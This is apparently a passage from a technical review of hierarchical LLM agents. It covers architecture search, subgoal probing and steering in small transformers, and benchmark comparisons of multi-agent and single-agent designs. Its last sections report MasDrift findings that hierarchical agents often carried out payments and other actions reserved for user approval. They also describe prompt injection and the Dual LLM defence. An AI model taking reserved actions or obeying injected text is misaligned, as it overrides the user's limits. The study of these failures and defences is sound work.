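A search can also cover the design of the whole agent, including how many levels it has. In ADAS, a 2024 system by Hu, Lu and Clune, a language model reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, writes a new agent as a program, and tests it on sample problems. The new agent joins the archive with its score, and the cycle repeats. AFlow, from the same year, organises the search as a tree. It picks a promising earlier design, has a language model change it, runs the result and records whether the change helped. Both systems search through programs, so in principle they could produce an orchestrator with subagents, a flat loop, or a vote among several attempts.

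A design may score well in such a search because it calls the model more often, so a high score does not show that its levels helped. The winner may also be lucky. Suppose a search tests 30 designs on 100 problems each, and every design has a true success rate of 50 per cent. Each score then has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of the 30 will typically score about 60 per cent. On new problems, it would be expected to score 50. A fair test therefore compares the winner, on new problems, with a hand-designed agent that can use as much compute per problem.

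### Reading and changing a network's subgoals

A network can also contain subgoals without being designed to. Kobayashi and colleagues trained small models from scratch to predict the next action of agents heading for particular places. The training data contained the agents' observations and actions, but no rewards or descriptions of their goals. Knowing where an agent is going makes its next move easier to predict, so a model trained this way might learn to represent the agent's current subgoal.

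One environment is a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. Each task is to step on coloured cells in a given order. The colours are numbered from 0 to 7, and the subgoals are the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. Each of the 16 training tasks consists of three subgoals in sequence, such as 0–1–4–5–2–3. In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to reach coloured areas by controlling the torque at each of its eight joints. Each subgoal there is a single colour.

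To look for subgoals in the grid-world model, Kobayashi and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a known fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Let e be the residual stream after a certain layer. The probe computes

p(g | e) = softmax(We)_g,

where g is a subgoal, W is a matrix of learned weights, and softmax turns the scores in We into probabilities. Training the probe changes only W. If the probe then predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

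The probes' accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle of the six-layer network, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among four subgoals. Even a perfect model would make some mistakes, because an agent that has just set off could be heading for any of several cells. The probes gave increasing probability to the correct subgoal as an agent moved on and its direction became clearer.

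A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information it has picked up. To test for use, researchers make a causal intervention, which means changing the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes. Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller between two layers:

e ← e + Ue,

where U is a square matrix. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, e = (1, 2), and U adds half of the second number to the first. The stream becomes (2, 2), and the later layers compute with that instead. (The real streams have 256 numbers.) A common way to steer a network is to add the same vector at every step. What Ue adds depends on e, so the same matrix can have different effects in different situations.

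They trained one such matrix for each subgoal, using the correct labels and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Then they switched the matrices on by hand, in the right order for a new task. In the grid world, the new task was 0–1–2–3–4–5–6–7–0–1–2–3, twice as long as any training task. None of its five transitions between subgoals occurs in the training tasks; for example, 2–3 never comes directly after 0–1. With this help, the models completed new tasks in both environments at a high rate.

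Control worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal up to the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that several layers work together to turn a subgoal into individual moves. If so, an intervention near the end would come too late to change those moves. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show where to intervene.

### Learning when to switch

Those controllers needed correct labels and a person to switch them on. Kobayashi and colleagues next froze the base model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to do without both. At each step t it has three parts at work:

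- an encoder proposes a code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μₜ and variance Σₜ;
- a switching unit outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1, and the code in force becomes zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁;
- a decoder turns zₜ into a matrix Uₜ, which changes the residual stream as before.

The old code stays active until β is 1, when the new proposal replaces it. If β is 1 at steps 1 and 10 and 0 at every step between, the first code stays active for nine steps while the base model produces the individual moves. HiPER's model makes a similar choice when it writes KEEP or SWITCH, but its subgoals are readable sentences.

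The metacontroller learns from recordings of successful agents by minimising

L = Σₜ [−log p(aₜ | o₁:ₜ, z₁:ₜ) + α · KL(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I))],

where a is the agent's action, o₁:ₜ are the observations so far, and N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate prediction of the recorded actions. The encoder gets some unusual help with this, because it also receives a summary of the whole recording, including what happens after step t. An agent's first few moves may fit a route to the red cell as well as one to the green cell. If the agent later arrives at red, the encoder can send a code for "go to red" from the start.

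Information about the future could also let the encoder simply pass on the next action at every step, without finding subgoals. The KL term penalizes this. It is zero when the encoder draws its proposal from the standard normal distribution and grows as the proposal carries more information. While β is 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can make a random one and avoid the penalty. It can therefore keep the total penalty low by producing one informative code per subgoal. The switching unit receives no information about the future, so it can still work when the agent acts on its own.

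In Kobayashi and colleagues' example runs, β stayed close to 0 except for jumps to nearly 1, which came almost exactly when the true subgoal changed. The loss did not directly require switches to be rare or β to be near 0 or 1.

The codes themselves were less reliable. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had been active when the ant reached the blue area and inserted them at step 30 of new runs. The ant then reached blue in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent without the intervention. They also tried to make the ant visit two colours in an order that never occurs in training, and the success rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. These codes came from runs with random proposals, so some were probably poor examples.

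The method depended on freezing the base model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the base model and the metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start of a run. HiPER needed a penalty to discourage the same behaviour. With a frozen base model that already represents subgoals, a little information about the current subgoal greatly improves the predictions. When both networks can change, they can reduce the loss in other ways, so the switches no longer have to match the subgoals. Moonshot froze its subagents to give the orchestrator steady conditions for learning, but here freezing also protected the structure that the metacontroller had to find.

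The ant results are clearer evidence for this because joint training started from the pretrained base model. In the grid world, it started from random weights, so the lack of pretraining may have caused the failure instead.

### Reinforcement learning on internal codes

Once the metacontroller has learned a set of codes, an upper level can use them as its actions. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal RL. The encoder is no longer usable because it needs the future, so a new policy, π(zₜ | e₁:ₜ), takes its place. It works in a loop:

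1. The policy reads the residual stream and chooses a code z.
2. The decoder turns z into a matrix U, and the base model acts under its control.
3. After each action, the switching unit computes β. The code stays in force as long as β is below a set threshold.
4. When β reaches the threshold, the policy reads the stream again and chooses the next code.

Only the policy learns, and everything else counts as part of its environment. A run in the grid world can last 100 steps, but the new task has only six subgoals, so the policy can complete it with about six decisions if the switches happen at the right times. Each decision consists of 8 numbers, compared with 256 in the residual stream. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

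When the base model sampled its own actions, it succeeded on this task about once in a million attempts. It reproduced sequences from its training data but did not try new combinations of subgoals. At 1,024 attempts per update, the number used for internal RL in the grid world, only about one update in a thousand of ordinary reinforcement learning would include a success, and the rest would give the model nothing to learn from.

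Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, Kobayashi and colleagues tried three alternatives. One was CompILE, an earlier method for finding options in recordings. The others were versions of internal RL, one with a jointly trained base model and one with β fixed at 1, so that the policy chose a new code at every step. All of these failed to learn the tasks within a million episodes. Internal RL with a frozen base model and learned switching reached a high median success rate over 30 runs in both environments.

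The failure with β fixed at 1 helps explain why the full method worked. The fixed version succeeded relatively often at the start, so choosing among codes made exploration easier even without longer time scales. But it did not improve with training. It had to assign credit for a single reward to a separate choice at every step, while the full method made only a few choices.

The discovery stage used neither labels nor rewards, but its settings depended on rewards. Kobayashi and colleagues tried seven values of α and, for each method, kept the settings that gave the best reinforcement learning results. In a new domain without a working reward, it might be hard to know which value of α produced useful subgoals.

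### From small models to language models

These experiments are good evidence that useful subgoals can form in a network that learns only to predict what comes next, but the conditions were favourable. Every recording consisted of subgoals from a short list, and the new tasks only recombined them. The metacontroller also needed clean demonstrations, although the base model could learn from noisier ones. The base models had six or eight layers. Judging by its layer sizes, the grid-world transformer has roughly 3 million parameters, while the language models in agents usually have billions. A language model also learns from text written for many different purposes, and there is no list of true subgoals to compare its switches with.

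As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the full method in a large language model. *metacontroller*, an open-source implementation on PyPI, includes code for tests on BabyAI, another grid world.

Researchers have used probes and interventions separately on language models. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained linear probes on a Llama-2-7B agent in ALFWorld, then steered the agent using the differences between its activations in successful and failed runs. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identified attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that read the current goal in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. When these heads read stored values from a different prompt, the model carried out a subtask from that prompt. Neither experiment trained an upper level to choose goals and decide when to change them.

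*Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) comes closer to this. It steers Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 32 codes, using one for each four-token chunk of text. At the first token of a chunk, a small routing network reads the residual stream and picks a code, and the software adds that code's vector to the stream for all four tokens. During training, the system samples eight sequences of codes and keeps the one that makes the correct text most probable. It then updates the codes, the routing network and the language model together. Across 24 combinations of models and question-answering datasets, accuracy averaged 6.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The codes also specialised. In six-digit arithmetic, for instance, removing particular codes affected particular parts of the calculation.

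But every code lasts for exactly four tokens, so the system never has to learn when a subgoal ends. The fixed length may also explain why training everything together did not cause the problem that Kobayashi and colleagues found, since the system can't switch codes once and then never again. An additional penalty encourages it to use a variety of codes. Yu and colleagues tested their method on question answering, which doesn't require an agent to keep a subgoal through many actions and results.

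*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to learned internal actions, but its policy chooses an action for every token, so it works on the same time scale as the model it steers. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that steering should change as a model reasons, because exploring ideas and checking them need different steering directions, and a constant vector only averages the two.

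A switching unit like the one in the metacontroller could time such changes, but no one has tested whether its switches would be meaningful in a language model. ALFWorld would be a reasonable first test because its tasks have recognisable stages. Researchers could freeze a trained language-model agent, add a metacontroller, and see whether β rises when the agent has found the cup and starts to clean it.

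## When does a hierarchical agent outperform a single agent?

Most comparisons between hierarchical and single agents vary more than the structure. A system with several agents usually uses more tokens and may attempt the same problem several times, and its designers often write a new prompt for each role. Suppose a single agent solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks. If three copies work independently, at least one is right 1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent of the time. A system that can recognise a right answer, for instance by running tests, would then nearly double the single agent's score without any coordination. The single agent would improve as much if it were allowed three attempts and could check its answers the same way.

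When a hierarchical agent and a single agent differ in more than structure, as in the case of Anthropic's research system, it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the hierarchy. A fairer test gives both designs the same model, tools, prompts and total computation. That test still leaves out speed, because subagents working in parallel can finish sooner while using more tokens.

### One comparison across six benchmarks

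Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to run a test of this kind. The current version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five designs. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and task prompts throughout. The designs are

- single: one agent in one loop;
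- independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them;
- decentralized: three agents debate until they reach a consensus;
- centralized: an orchestrator divides the task among three subagents over several rounds and combines their results;
- hybrid: the centralized design with some direct messages between subagents.

The centralized design is the closest to a two-level agent. The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change from using other designs.

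| Benchmark | Single agent, per cent | Centralized | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% | Centralized, +80.8% |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9 | −1.2% | Decentralized, +5.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, document search | 31.8 | +0.2% | Decentralized, +9.2% |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 52.2 | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
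| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |

An orchestrator helped a great deal on one benchmark, made little difference on three and hurt performance on two. It raised the score by 28 percentage points on Finance Agent and lowered it by 29 percentage points on PlanCraft. All four multi-agent designs did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, by 39 to 70 per cent.

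The records of individual runs suggest why. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralized system assigned one subagent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third subagent did necessary work. In Finance Agent, one subagent could read regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at effects on operations. The single agent had to research these topics one at a time and covered each less fully.

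Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination helps when a task divides into independent parts. They gave Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost equal scores for complexity (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so complexity alone does not explain the difference between their results. However, they did not measure how well each task divides before seeing the results. Their explanation fits the two extreme cases, but it would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the result on a new benchmark.

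Kim and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how they matched computation. In one place they say that they matched the maximum number of iterations, with the single agent getting more rounds to make up for working alone. Elsewhere they say that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three subagents of a centralized system up to 45 between them. The centralized system also had nearly the same success rate but about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens.

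If the centralized system did use more computation, its losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because a smaller budget can't have caused them. Its gain on Finance Agent would be harder to interpret, because a single agent with three times the tokens might also have searched more sources.

### Does a good single agent leave room for improvement?

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already scores above about 45 per cent. The figure comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 configurations. In that model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

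0.040 − 0.236 b,

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when b exceeds 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent.

Neither number in this formula is well established. The true value of the one estimated at 0.040 could easily be zero or negative. The estimate of 0.236 is statistically significant if all 260 configurations count as separate evidence (p = 0.004), but they share only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, p rises to 0.105, which is too high to rule out chance. They nevertheless call the threshold their most robust finding. The term that passes their stricter tests is the single agent's score on its own, which shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for several.

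Their results on the two software benchmarks are a more direct check. In 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the best of the four multi-agent designs beat the single agent if the single agent scored below 45 per cent, and did not if it scored 45 or more. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent scored 65 per cent and the debate design scored 70.

This check favours the multi-agent designs because it compares the single agent with the best of four. If all five designs were equally good, the best of the four would beat the single agent about 80 per cent of the time. Each score also depends on only 20 tasks, so the nine wins below the threshold are not surprising. The results above the threshold are more informative because in six of the seven cases, none of the four designs beat the single agent. This is fair evidence that extra agents don't help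 a strong single agent on these tasks. The evidence that they help a poor one is weaker. On Terminal-Bench, adding an orchestrator lowered performance even though the single agent averaged only 34.4 per cent.

### What an orchestrator does to errors

An orchestrator can also check its subagents' work. Kim and colleagues report that the independent design amplified errors 17.2 times and the centralized design only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. The two designs' failure rates differed much less. The independent design failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and the centralized design on 53.7 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for the single agent.

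The independent design is also easy to beat because nothing in it compares the three outputs. A vote among the agents, or a test of each answer, would catch some errors without an orchestrator. The centralized system does seem to have kept track of facts better than a single agent did. It failed to use something it had already established in 8.3 per cent of cases, against a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent.

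### How well can the best design be predicted?

The statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variance in performance on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). With a different measure of each language model's ability, R² rose to 0.413. A much simpler version, which used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little.

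Choosing a design is easier than predicting its score. Kim and colleagues report that their predictive model picked the best of the five designs for 87 per cent of left-out configurations. It did worse on newer language models, wrongly predicting that the hybrid design would come first on BrowseComp-Plus for each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

Those three models are the newest in the study, and their results don't fit the idea that better models make an orchestrator unnecessary. The centralized design raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 44 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 48, while the older models' average gain on this benchmark was close to zero. One benchmark is too little to establish a trend, and models have improved a good deal since these three.

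### The argument that messages lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from information theory that a single agent should be the default choice. They write I(Y; X) for the mutual information between Y and X, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the correct answer. The argument, published in April 2026, runs as follows:

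1. A single agent has the full context C, including all its earlier reasoning.
2. In a multi-agent system, later agents work from messages M = g(C). The function g may involve chance, but it has no source of information about Y other than C.
3. Processing cannot add information about Y, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). This is a standard theorem called the data processing inequality.
4. An agent with C could write the message M itself and then do whatever the multi-agent system would have done with it. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the multi-agent system's.
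5. If a single agent uses its context perfectly and both systems have the same budget for reasoning, the single agent should do at least as well.

Suppose Y is whether the reporting package in the database migration needs its times corrected, and both answers are equally likely. The billing subagent's full record, C, gives the answer, so I(Y; C) = 1 bit and an ideal reader is never wrong. If the subagent's report, M, mentions how times are handled in 80 per cent of cases, whichever answer is true, then I(Y; M) = 0.8 bits. In the other 20 per cent, the orchestrator has to guess and will be wrong half the time, so its overall error rate can't be lower than 10 per cent.

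### Tests with equal budgets for reasoning

Tran and Kiela tested the conclusion on FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and limited the total number of tokens each system could use for intermediate reasoning. A single agent could use all of these tokens in one call, while the multi-agent systems had to divide them.

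Two of the designs have a planner above a set of workers. In the sequential design, the planner splits the question into ordered steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the parallel design, the workers solve separate subtasks at the same time. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of these two designs, a single agent, and a debate between two equal agents, over all models and both sets of questions.

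| Reasoning tokens | Single agent | Planner, sequential workers | Planner, parallel workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the best average at budgets of 500 tokens or more. Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because no system produced useful reasoning with so few. Larger budgets helped debate catch up, but the sequential design stayed about four points behind.

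The systems could use fewer tokens than the budget allowed. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions correctly as a single agent than in the sequential design, while using roughly half as many reasoning tokens. Tran and Kiela warn that Google's interface reports these counts only approximately.

One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored higher than the ordinary single agent at every budget, for example 47.0 per cent against 41.9 at 5,000 tokens. A single agent prompted to compare interpretations before answering reached 45.5, so a better prompt could account for much of that lead.

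The two designs also failed on different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both designs answered 265 correctly, the single agent alone answered another 124, and the sequential system alone answered another 72. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question. This helped when the single agent had stopped looking too soon, but it also led the system away from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning, but the system gave a different one.

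### Where the premises fail

The theorem is sound, but premise 4 assumes an ideal reader who can work out everything that a context implies. The inequality also applies to a single agent's own reasoning, which is a function of what the agent has read and so adds no information about the answer in this sense. Yet that reasoning clearly helps. In Tran and Kiela's own results, raising the limit from 100 tokens to 1,000 increased the single agent's accuracy from 29.0 to 41.8 per cent. A message from another agent can help in the same way, by stating a conclusion that the reader would have struggled to reach.

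Premise 5 requires perfect use of context, which current models don't achieve, as the tests by Yen and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues showed. Tran and Kiela accept this and include it in their theory. If a model effectively reads a degraded version of its context, C̃, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M) still holds, but I(Y; C̃) may be smaller than I(Y; M).

They tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential system was clearly ahead at 70 per cent. Masking tokens gave a similar result. When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead at the highest level of damage. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent led throughout.

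These results offer only limited support for adding levels, because irrelevant sentences are closer than random tokens to what fills a real agent's context. But the test provides little evidence about very long contexts, and the systems had no tools.

Tools matter because they undermine premise 2. A subagent that searches the web or runs a test obtains observations O that were not in C, so its message is M = g(C, O). An orchestrator that keeps C and receives M then has

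I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C),

where the last term is the information that the message adds to what the orchestrator already had. This can be large. The Finance Agent results fit this account because each subagent read different sources, and so do the PlanCraft results, where every agent could see the same inventory.

A single agent could make the same observations itself. It would then have both C and O, and the inequality would favour it again, but only if everything fits in its context. Otherwise it has to condense or discard some of what it has read, as the context-folding agent of Sun and colleagues does, so it also loses information.

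The argument is therefore strongest when everything relevant fits comfortably in one context and the agents only reason about it. It is much weaker when an agent has to collect most of its information as it works. The migration falls between these cases because each package needs its own reading and testing, but a discovery in one package may matter to all the others.

### Which level fails?

Better planning will help a two-level agent that does badly only if planning was the problem. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (March 2026), Aghzal, Stein and Yao separated the two levels by giving agents plans that had been corrected by hand. The 104 tasks were on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. People had already marked the essential intermediate steps of each task, and Aghzal and colleagues turned these into short plans.

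Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4 per cent of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3 per cent. Most failures must therefore have come from carrying out the plan. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go directly to an address failed because the page did not exist. The share of invalid actions was 34 per cent when the model had to describe each action in full, but only 2 per cent when it chose from a numbered list of possible actions.

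GPT-5 nano's planning was also imperfect. Its plain-English plans averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 3.0 for human plans, and 29 per cent of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. Writing the plans in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each step requires and changes, reduced that share to 15 per cent. Agents that used the PDDL plans did almost as well as agents with human plans, so better initial planning would add little.

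Replanning once after a failure helped more and clearly raised the success rate, although the new plans resembled the human ones less. By then the agent had seen how the site worked, so it could choose subgoals it was able to carry out.

These are small models, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes on the page. GPT-5 nano also judged whether each task had succeeded, and people checked only a sample. But the result agrees with Park and Kwon, who blamed the planner for very few of their agent's failures. In another experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, using the strong model for the subagents worked better than using it as the orchestrator, though only by 2 to 5 points.

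*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, October 2026) tests the levels of a hierarchical agent by replacing them one at a time in a simulation of cyber defence. A planner chooses which part of a computer network to defend and can change its choice every five steps. At every step, an executor places a decoy there, disconnects a machine or does nothing. In the first version, both learned by reinforcement learning (RL), with separate training for each size of network. Doppalapudi and colleagues then replaced the planner with a language model that had no training on the task, and afterwards replaced the executor as well.

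The table shows the percentage of steps in which a scripted attacker disrupted a server, its final goal, for Llama 3.3 70B. Lower percentages are better.

| Planner | Executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | RL | 1.22 | 5.10 | 15.20 |
| Language model | RL | 16.45 | 3.20 | 9.25 |
| Language model | Language model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Replacing only the planner helped on the two larger networks but seriously hurt performance on the smallest. Replacing both levels almost stopped the attacker on all three. The smaller Qwen3-32B also did well in both roles, but a 3-billion-parameter model did badly, and a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in security did badly when the network was large.

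Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that a better planner helps only when execution is good. On the largest network, three different language models used as planners produced exactly the same scores, which suggests that the trained executor was an unusually tight bottleneck. Either the planners all chose equivalent parts of the network, or the executor behaved in much the same way whatever they chose.

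The trained executor had also learned alongside a different planner, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Doppalapudi and colleagues did not test a trained planner with a language model as executor, so they can't separate the benefit of a better executor from the benefit of using the same model at both levels. They used a single random seed, and they had no flat agent for comparison, so a language model without a planner might have done just as well.

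In some systems the weak point is communication between levels. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, Agha and Miqdad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write unit tests for 30 programming tasks, with three runs of each design. A fixed sequence of agents succeeded in 92.2 per cent of runs, a single agent in 81.1 per cent and a hierarchy under a supervisor in 54.4 per cent. The hierarchy also cost nearly four times as much per task as the single agent. In every failed hierarchy task they examined, Agha and Miqdad found that the supervisor had not passed on information it received.

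This small test used one model, one benchmark and prompts that were not tuned for each design. A supervisor with better instructions might have passed on what its workers needed. But the sequence of agents also divided the work and did better than the single agent, so the problem in this test appears to have been the supervisor rather than the division of labour.

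## Does separating the levels make an agent easier to check and harder to misdirect?

Agha and Miqdad could trace their hierarchy's failures to the supervisor because its agents communicated in writing. Since the first agent programs built on GPT-4 appeared in 2023, supporters of hierarchical designs have argued that written subgoals make an agent safer as well as more capable. Nobody can read a plan directly from a network's weights, but when subgoals are written in English, a person can spot a bad one and rewrite it or stop the agent before it acts. The user can also state limits in the same language as the task, and the software can repeat them at every step.

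Separating the levels also shortens the record a person has to read. In the database migration, the full record is 1.8 million tokens long. If the orchestrator's instructions to each of its twelve subagents are as long as the 500-token report each one returns, the instructions and reports together come to 12,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the full record.

### Does the written plan drive the behaviour?

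Reading an agent's plan is useful only if the agent follows it, and agents often don't. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, a flat agent with a plan in its context still did badly on long tasks. TypeGo's first action often differed from its eventual plan. A network can also represent subgoals that it never writes down, as Kobayashi and colleagues' small models did.

Written instructions influence a subagent more when it starts with a fresh context. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the orchestrator's brief is all the context a subagent receives. A reviewer can test the brief's influence by changing one condition in it and rerunning the subagent. But the brief doesn't show why the orchestrator chose that subgoal or how the subagent will interpret it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal assistants, notes that such a brief is not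 a typed contract that software could check.

### How a condition gets lost

Suppose the company adds a condition to the migration: do not change the public interface, meaning the functions that customers' own programs call. The work on the billing package might go as follows:

1. The orchestrator gives the billing subagent the same instructions as before. It leaves out the new condition because nothing in its plan involves the interface.
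2. Version 3 of the library uses "get" in function names where version 2 used "fetch". To be consistent, the subagent renames billing's public function `fetch_invoice` to `get_invoice` and updates every use of it in the package, including the tests.
3. The tests pass, and the subagent truthfully reports this.
4. The orchestrator still has the condition in its context, but nothing in the report conflicts with it, so it accepts the work.
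5. Customers' programs that call `fetch_invoice` stop working.

A reviewer could have read both messages and missed the problem, because it is harder to notice a missing condition than a wrong one.

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed a user's limits when nobody is trying to mislead them. They wrote 600 simulated office tasks in which the agent must do some preparation but certain actions are reserved for the user's approval. For example, an agent may check pending payments to suppliers and draft a batch, but it must not issue the payments. The tools for the reserved actions are available throughout. The table gives percentages of tasks, averaged over five language models.

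| Design | Completed all required steps | Carried out a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1 | 0.4 |
| Network of equal agents | 86.1 | 0.7 |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 93.9 | 2.7 |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1 | 11.7 |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6 | 19.8 |

The hierarchies completed more of the permitted work but also carried out more of the actions the user had reserved. Adding a third level of supervisors raised completion by half a point and violations by 8 points. Networks of eight equal-ranking agents rarely carried out reserved actions, so the number of agents was not the cause.

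Xu and colleagues attribute the losses they found to the way supervisors restate a task. Even in the deepest hierarchy, which had three handovers, more than 70 per cent of the losses occurred at the first. If every handover were equally risky, the first would account for only about a third.

Their figures support this explanation only in part. In the three-level hierarchy, agents using Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the language model that judged the records found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3 per cent. The judge detected 83 per cent of such cases in a sample labelled by people, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the agents that carried out reserved actions apparently had the limit in their context. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit was weakened or missing in 50.5 per cent of tasks, but agents carried out reserved actions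 in only 1.0 per cent.

Repeating the user's condition in every brief would therefore solve only part of the problem. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes how a constraint can remain in the prompt but no longer govern the action that matters. It proposes that software store constraints separately and check them before critical actions.

The choice of model for each level also matters. Averaged over all the hierarchies, teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out reserved actions in 1.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 9.4 per cent for teams of the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. The rate rose to 24.9 per cent when Sol supervised Nano workers. Sol often left out the limit when it delegated, and Nano was more likely to act when the limit was missing. Developers often put a strong model above cheaper ones to save money, so testing the strong model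 alone could give them false confidence.

Xu and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a separate agent reads only the user's original request and the tool descriptions, and writes a rule for each tool. Software then checks every call against these rules, whatever the supervisors have said. This defence reduced violations with every model and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. In the second, each supervisor passes down a set of permissions that it may narrow but never widen. This defence stopped all the violations, but supervisors narrowed the permissions so much that completion fell by up to 36.3 points.

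Rules about tools might not protect the public interface, because the billing subagent is allowed to edit the file where it renames the function. A program that lists the public functions before and after the work and rejects any difference would catch the change. In Claude Code, the company could also put the condition in the project's written rules, which would usually reach each subagent without the orchestrator having to pass them on.

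### A planner that never reads untrusted text

Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and a language model may treat a sentence in one of them as a command, which is called prompt injection. Better training makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Separating the levels offers a stronger defence if the level that decides what to do never reads the untrusted text.

Willison (2023) proposed an early version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the user requests a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as a variable, $VAR1. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize $VAR1, the quarantined model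 writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2, without having read the email or the summary.

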